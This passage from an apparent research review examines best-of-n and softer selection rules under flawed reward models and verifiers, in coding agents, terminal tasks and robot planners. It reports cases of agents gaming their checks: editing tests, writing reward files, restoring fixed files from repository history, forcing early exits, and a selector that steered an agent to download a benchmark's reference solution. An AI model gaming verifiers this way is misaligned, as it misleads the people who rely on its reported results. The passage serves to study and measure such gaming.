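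A small m also protects against one abnormally high score. With N = 128 and m = 11, the highest-scoring candidate appears in only 8% of subsets, while best-of-128 would always return it. But if several gamed candidates have the same answer, their votes add up. If eight of the 128 share a wrong answer and outscore all the others, that answer wins 51% of the subsets.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that when N is large and m grows with N, but more slowly, the subsets accurately reproduce the distribution of best-of-m winners. The most common winner can still be wrong, and the method then returns that wrong answer almost every time.

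They tested three language models with two reward models on five benchmarks, and their method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. On MATH-500 with 128 candidates, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points. The largest gain raised accuracy from 51.6% to 62.9%, but an older method that adds up the scores of candidates with the same answer also reached 62.9%, and a plain majority vote reached 60.7%. Most of that improvement therefore came from voting, which needs no resampling.

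Voting requires final answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, and two patches to the date function will rarely be identical. A harness could group patches by their outputs on a set of new dates, but special-cased patches that keep the original calculation would all return the same miscounts as the original function, so their votes would be counted together.

### When wrong answers pass the check

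Coding agents often have a simpler score than a reward model, namely whether a program passes its tests. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines the limits of repeated sampling when such checks are imperfect.

Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time, correct programs always pass the harness's check, and 5% of wrong programs pass too. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass, 45 are wrong and pass, and 855 fail. If the harness samples until a program passes, it returns a correct one in 100 of 145 cases, or 69%. More attempts can't raise this figure, because each passing program has the same 31% chance of being wrong. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt does better without any selection.

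None of the rules that use only the score can improve this ratio. Passing programs all have the same score, so soft selection weights them equally at every temperature, and a quantilizer or the chi-squared rule scales their probabilities by the same factor. Softer selection only lets through some failing programs. If it returned a failing program half the time, 34% of the results would be correct, 16% would be wrong but pass, and 50% would visibly fail.

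That reduction in hidden errors may have some value, since a user can recognize a failed test. But the harness could achieve the same reduction by returning nothing half the time. Separating correct programs from wrong ones requires other information, such as further tests. Caution could supply some of that information if the wrong programs look unusual, but a program with a subtle mistake may look much like a correct one.

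### From single answers to agents

All the experiments on these rules concern single answers to fixed prompts, drawn from chat questions, harmful requests, school mathematics and multiple-choice tests. The models didn't run tools, revise their answers after seeing the scores, or change the environment in which a later answer would be judged. Answers with large scoring errors entered the pool by chance and were then selected. After an agent has run the tests many times, every candidate's score may contain such an error, and these experiments don't measure how much milder selection helps in that case. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make over-optimization worse, but they didn't test any.

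The number of candidates also differs. The decline under caution's baseline was most severe at 512 answers, and the main voting results used 128, but few harnesses could complete that many agent runs. With five runs, the square-root rule would set m to 2, and the vote would depend on comparisons between pairs.

Calibration would also take a lot of work. HedgeTune requires the true quality of many candidates, which for an agent means completing long tasks and grading the results with tests or reviewers the agent can't influence. A new model, prompt or harness could move the peak, and the designer would have to calibrate again.

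Selecting at every turn would take less compute, but the ratio cap for the whole run would be the product of the caps at each turn. For soft best-of-4 with scores between 0 and 1, a temperature of τ = 0.5 gives a cap of 2.8 at each turn, which allows a ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁸ over 41 turns. Keeping the cap for the whole run at 4 would require a temperature of about 22, which would make a candidate with the maximum score less than 5% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of zero.

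## What experiments with acting agents show

Experiments on selection with acting agents usually report how many tasks the agents complete, but few also measure gaming. Bhandari and colleagues measured both for language-model agents on long terminal tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots a deliberately faulty score and increased the number of candidates.

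### Selection at every turn of a terminal task

Bhandari and colleagues ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times in each setting, for 356 attempts per setting. The models proposing actions were Qwen3.6-35B and the larger K2-Horizon-375B, which comes from the researchers' own institute. The selector was either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each of which solves more than 80% of the benchmark's tasks on its own. It received the proposed commands but not the reasoning behind them. It had to look for genuine progress and mark down premature submissions and repeats of failed commands.

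The pass rates below are averages over the two selectors.

| Proposing model | Candidates per turn | Pass rate | Turns per attempt | Tokens, compared with no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 times |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 40 to 41 | 5.2 to 5.7 times |
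| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 times |

The largest gain came when Kimi-K3 chose among eight actions proposed by Qwen, which then passed 58.1% of attempts. Two candidates per turn gave about the same results as one. K2-Horizon gained mainly because fewer attempts ran out of context, while Qwen submitted fewer wrong solutions.

Selection also changed how the agents worked. The selectors favored actions that edited files or ran tests over actions that only read files. On 36 difficult tasks, a model judge checked a sample of attempts for bad habits. The share of Qwen's attempts that relied on tests that could not fail fell from 58% to 41–44% with selection. K2-Horizon showed no significant change on this measure.

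The selector sometimes made the agent fail a task it could pass without selection. One task asks for a report that labels three data sources source_a, source_b and source_c, and Qwen passed it all four times without selection. In a run with selection, five of the eight candidates at one turn wrote a script with the right labels but did not run it. The selector, Kimi-K3, chose a candidate that ran its script but used the labels a, b and c. The agent later checked the report against its own wrong labels, and the selector approved the submission because that check had passed.

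Bhandari and colleagues also derive a condition under which turn-level selection helps. They value each action by the agent's chance of passing the task if it takes that action and then continues without selection. Selection raises the pass rate if, on average over the situations the agent reaches, the best candidate's advantage over an average candidate is larger than its advantage over the selected one. But a pass is whatever the verifier accepts, so actions that lead to a successful exploit also get a high value.

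### The check for gaming

Bhandari and colleagues examined all 2,300 passing attempts, using a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge. The judge ran as an agent with access to the tests, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt. It flagged edits to the tests, writes to the file that stores the reward, copying from the reference solution and fetching the answer from outside the environment. It did not flag installing packages or reading documentation.

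The judge found gaming in 4 of the 430 passing attempts without selection (0.9%) and in 13 of the 1,870 with selection (0.7%). No setting differed significantly from its baseline. Of the 13 cases, 9 came from runs with four candidates per turn and 4 from runs with eight, so gaming did not increase with the number of candidates.

In most of the 17 cases, the agent exploited the environment or the verifier. In three, it restored the corrected version of a file from the repository's history instead of fixing the file. In three others, it made a program exit early to skip the code that crashed. Gaming was concentrated here too, with at least 11 of the 17 cases coming from four tasks.

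In one case, on a task called mteb-retrieve, the selector itself chose the shortcut. At turn 21, it picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository, on the grounds that the source code there probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it picked actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector that rates actions only by progress can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous. Each of these steps could pass for research, and turn-level selection can make such a sequence much more likely because its effects multiply across turns. The judge found only one such case, though, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens.

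### How large an increase the check could have missed

With so few cases, the data are compatible with a wide range of effects. The table shows gamed passes as a share of all attempts, including failures. The ranges are exact 95% intervals for the ratio between the two rates, calculated by treating attempts as independent.

| Candidates per turn | Gamed passes | Rate compared with no selection | 95% range | Largest possible increase |
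|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 712 | | | |
| 4 | 9 of 1,424 | 1.1 times | 0.3 to 5.0 | 2.4 times |
| 8 | 4 of 1,424 | 0.5 times | 0.1 to 2.7 | 4.1 times |
| 4 and 8 together | 13 of 2,848 | 0.8 times | 0.25 to 3.4 | 3.3 times |

The last column shows what a selector that always preferred gaming could achieve, if a single action is enough to game a task and the model proposes such actions at a constant rate. It is the number of actions drawn per attempt with selection, divided by the number without it. For K2-Horizon with four candidates, that is 4 × 41 = 164 actions divided by 69.5, or 2.4. The ratio is less than four because selection shortened the runs.

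The data can't rule out even this worst selector with four candidates. They seem to rule it out with eight, since 4.1 lies above the range, but attempts on the same task resemble each other, so the true ranges are wider. Overall, selection could have more than tripled the gaming rate or cut it by three-quarters.

The main difficulty is the low starting rate. An experiment would need about 2,500 passing attempts with selection and 2,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.9%. If the starting rate were 12.6%, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's cyber tasks, about 150 of each would be enough. Such rates are not unusual. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested gamed at non-negligible rates in most of their eight settings, five of which involved no coding.

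Checking only the attempts that pass also misses gaming that fails. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, recorded gaming attempts in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. In 10.2% of runs, the agent submitted work that clearly bypassed the verifier. The benchmark's defences caught all of these bypasses, so checking only rewarded runs would have found no gaming. The rate of submitted bypasses ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

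The judge in Bhandari and colleagues' check could also miss cases of gaming, and it came from the same model family as one of the selectors. If that selector and the judge both classify the same shortcuts as legitimate, the judge will miss the gaming that the selector favors.

The selector's instructions also matter. The selector was a strong model that read each command and looked for real progress, so it could reject a shortcut that a test suite would reward. The low gaming rate is therefore evidence about a fairly good selector, but it is little evidence about selection by a flawed score.

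### Coding agents with other kinds of selection

*SpecBench* comes closer to testing a flawed score, because its search programs use only the visible tests when they choose between versions of a program. Of the three it compares, Linear refines one version repeatedly and returns the last, so it never selects. Autoresearch also refines repeatedly but returns the version with the best visible score. AIDE, which chose the table of stored outputs over a real compiler, searches several branches.

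Selecting by the visible score had no consistent effect on the gap between visible and hidden results. For Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three programs. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and did best on the hidden tests with AIDE. OpenCode, an open-source harness, had its largest gap with AIDE. The lack of a consistent effect fits the near-perfect visible scores, which give a selector little basis for choosing.

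The typical gap also grew late in the search under both AIDE and Linear. Since Linear doesn't select, its growing gap must come from the agent's own revisions. The gap measures gaming only indirectly, because it also includes failures that don't involve gaming.

Selection that uses other evidence can reduce gaming substantially. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a separate verifier model accepted or rejected each program a coding agent submitted, and the agents received its rejections as feedback. Every verifier tested lowered the share of delivered programs that gamed the evaluator, in several cases to zero or nearly zero. Even the verifiers that let almost no gaming through rejected some genuine solutions. Asking the coding agent to review its own work helped less. This lowered the gaming rate for every agent tested, but most agents still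 produced confirmed cases of gaming.

Other experiments increased the number of candidates and measured success. Kwok and colleagues raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 49.8% to 54.3% by increasing the candidates per turn from one to nine. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), a model predicted the result of each command, so an agent could simulate up to 16 runs before acting in the real environment. The harness selected the run with the best predicted outcome. GPT-5.4's real success rate on the AppWorld benchmark rose from 52.3% with one simulated run to 65.3% with 16. These gains show that a predicted score can remain useful as n grows, but success rates also include any gamed runs that the benchmark's grader accepts.

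### Robots with a faulty verifier

Khattar and colleagues controlled the errors in the score directly. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns images and a written instruction into short sequences of robot movements called action chunks. The simulated robot had to move objects without grasping them wrongly or touching obstacles or human hands. The experiment covered 60 cases, with ten episodes for each setting.

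At each decision, the policy sampled up to 75 chunks. A verifier simulated the next five control steps for each chunk and scored it on safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carried out the best-scoring chunk and then chose again, up to 40 times in an episode. Khattar and colleagues introduced three faults into the verifier's simulation but left the robot's actual environment unchanged. One fault added random errors, typically 10 centimetres, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

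| Selection | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Averaged across the three faults, selection with the faulty score reduced the robot's safety violations from 10.3% without selection to 9.1%, about a fifth of the reduction with a perfect verifier.

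Results did get worse on some groups of tasks as n increased. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, when the arm in the verifier's simulation responded too strongly, violations rose from 10% at n = 30 to 18% at n = 75, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and the rise in violations was four episodes out of 50. Violations still rose, from 13% to 20%, when they ran 18 episodes per case instead of ten, but with 90 episodes at each setting, a difference this large could easily be chance.

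The clearest evidence of gaming comes from the scores in a task where the robot had to place a frying pan and the predicted positions contained errors. The average score of the selected chunks rose from 0.119 at n = 5 to 0.196 at n = 75. When Khattar and colleagues rescored the same chunks with a perfect simulator, the average fell from 0.004 to −0.001 over the same range. The robot almost never completed the task, although it always did with a perfect verifier and enough candidates.

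A faulty verifier can select an unsafe action because it fails to predict the violation, or because it predicts the violation but gives more weight to progress. To isolate the first cause, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions with errors in the predicted positions, removed every candidate chunk that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. The number of unsafe choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. A filter based on the verifier's predictions can't prevent these choices, because the verifier predicts that they are safe. Part of the increase may come from the counting, which excluded decisions where the verifier predicted every candidate to be unsafe. There were 268 such decisions at n = 5 and none at n = 75.

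### How much softer selection helped the robots

Khattar and colleagues then tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates. A larger value of its parameter β favors high scores more strongly. If one candidate's score is higher than another's by the typical spread of scores, it is e^β times as likely to be chosen. The table shows the settings they highlight for each fault.

| Fault | Soft setting | Violations, hard and soft | Safe completion, hard and soft |
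|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | β = 16 | 7.8%, 5.2% | 48.7%, 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | β = 8 | 9.5%, 7.2% | 47.8%, 52.2% |
| Errors in object positions | β = 2 | 9.8%, 8.2% | 44.5%, 45.8% |

These improvements are modest and uncertain. The first, a drop from 47 to 31 violations in 600 episodes, falls just short of statistical significance. Khattar and colleagues also identified the best β on the same cases they used to measure its effect. No single β was best for both safety and completion under every fault.

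The settings that helped most were barely soft. At β = 16, a candidate that leads another by one typical spread in score is about nine million times as likely to be chosen, so the rule randomizes only between candidates with almost equal scores. If the scores at a decision span four times their typical spread, the ratio cap for 75 candidates is about 75 at β = 8 or 16, and 73 at β = 2. It falls to 6.8 at β = 0.5, but that setting lost most of the benefit. The settings that improved the results therefore give almost no protection in the worst case, even at a single decision.

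Under two of the faults, soft selection had a higher safe-completion rate than hard selection with a perfect verifier (49.8%). The difference may be due to chance or to how chunks are scored. Even the perfect verifier scores only five steps ahead, so the chunk it scores highest is not always best for the whole task, and choosing among chunks with nearly equal scores does little harm.

Khattar and colleagues also tuned the weights on safety and progress for each fault. This reduced violations on the hardest tasks involving human hands, but results were mixed overall. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1% on the cases not used for fitting. With errors in object positions, the best fit set the safety weight to zero.

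Unlike coding agents, these robots use a policy that samples chunks without reasoning in text about the score and without testing or revising the chunks. The verifier's errors can therefore influence the robots only through selection, so softer selection should help them more than it helps a coding agent that has already revised its work against the tests.

### Planning against a learned reward

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found larger harms in robots that search for plans that score well on a reward learned from human preferences. Their planner starts from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. At each step, it draws 256 variations of that policy's plan, averages them with weights based on the learned reward, and carries out the first action of the result. A temperature setting controls how much more weight the best-scoring plans get.

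In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips to train the reward, and when he reached a decision, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search but failed in all 20 with harder search. The imitating policy succeeded every time without search. Accurate labels on ordinary clips therefore did not make the reward reliable on the plans that the search favoured.

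Best-of-n also failed when its reward was trained on 500 artificially labelled pairs. Choosing the best of 16 or more plans gave worse results than a single random variation.

Bakshi and Bose derive how much selection can safely rely on such a score. Let σ be the spread of the score's errors across the proposed plans, and D the chi-squared divergence between the selected plans and the proposals. The true gain from selection is then at least

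gain in score − σ√D.

If the designer knows nothing about the errors except σ, no better guarantee is possible. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no selection rule can guarantee an improvement.

The same bound applies to a quantilizer, for which D is 1/q − 1. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a spread of 1 and the errors have a spread of 0.5.

| q | Average gain in score | Largest loss from errors | Guaranteed gain |
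|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.298 |
| 0.25 | 1.271 | 0.866 | 0.405 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 1.500 | 0.255 |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 4.975 | −2.310 |

Under these assumptions, the chi-squared rule from the previous section has the best guarantee. Bakshi and Bose estimated σ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals and used it to set the rule's strength. This was the safest remedy they tested, but on two of the arm tasks it achieved only 86% to 94% of what the imitating policy achieved without planning. That policy was already close to the best possible on those tasks, so search could improve on it only slightly. The rule also can't detect an error in the score if the person ranking the pairs makes the same error. Labelling the planner's own plans helped most.

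### No test of a quantilizer on language-model agents

None of these studies tests a true quantilizer on a language-model agent, and no other published study appears to. Bhandari and colleagues always execute the selector's first choice. The soft and chi-squared rules ran on robots, and Carey's quantilizers learned from human play in simulated control tasks and a video game. Wahi compares selection with training and prompting, but only through mathematics, published results and a small numerical example.

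A basic comparison of quantilization and best-of-n would be feasible. Khattar and colleagues saved all 75 candidates at each decision and later applied another selection rule to them. A researcher could do the same with complete agent runs, saving 20 for each task and grading them with hidden tests. Choosing at random from the top five would approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/4, and the same runs would give the results of best-of-4 and of a single draw. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, this would take 1,780 runs, half the 3,560 that Bhandari and colleagues ran. However, the tasks would need a higher gaming rate than Terminal-Bench's, or the comparison would again depend on a few cases.
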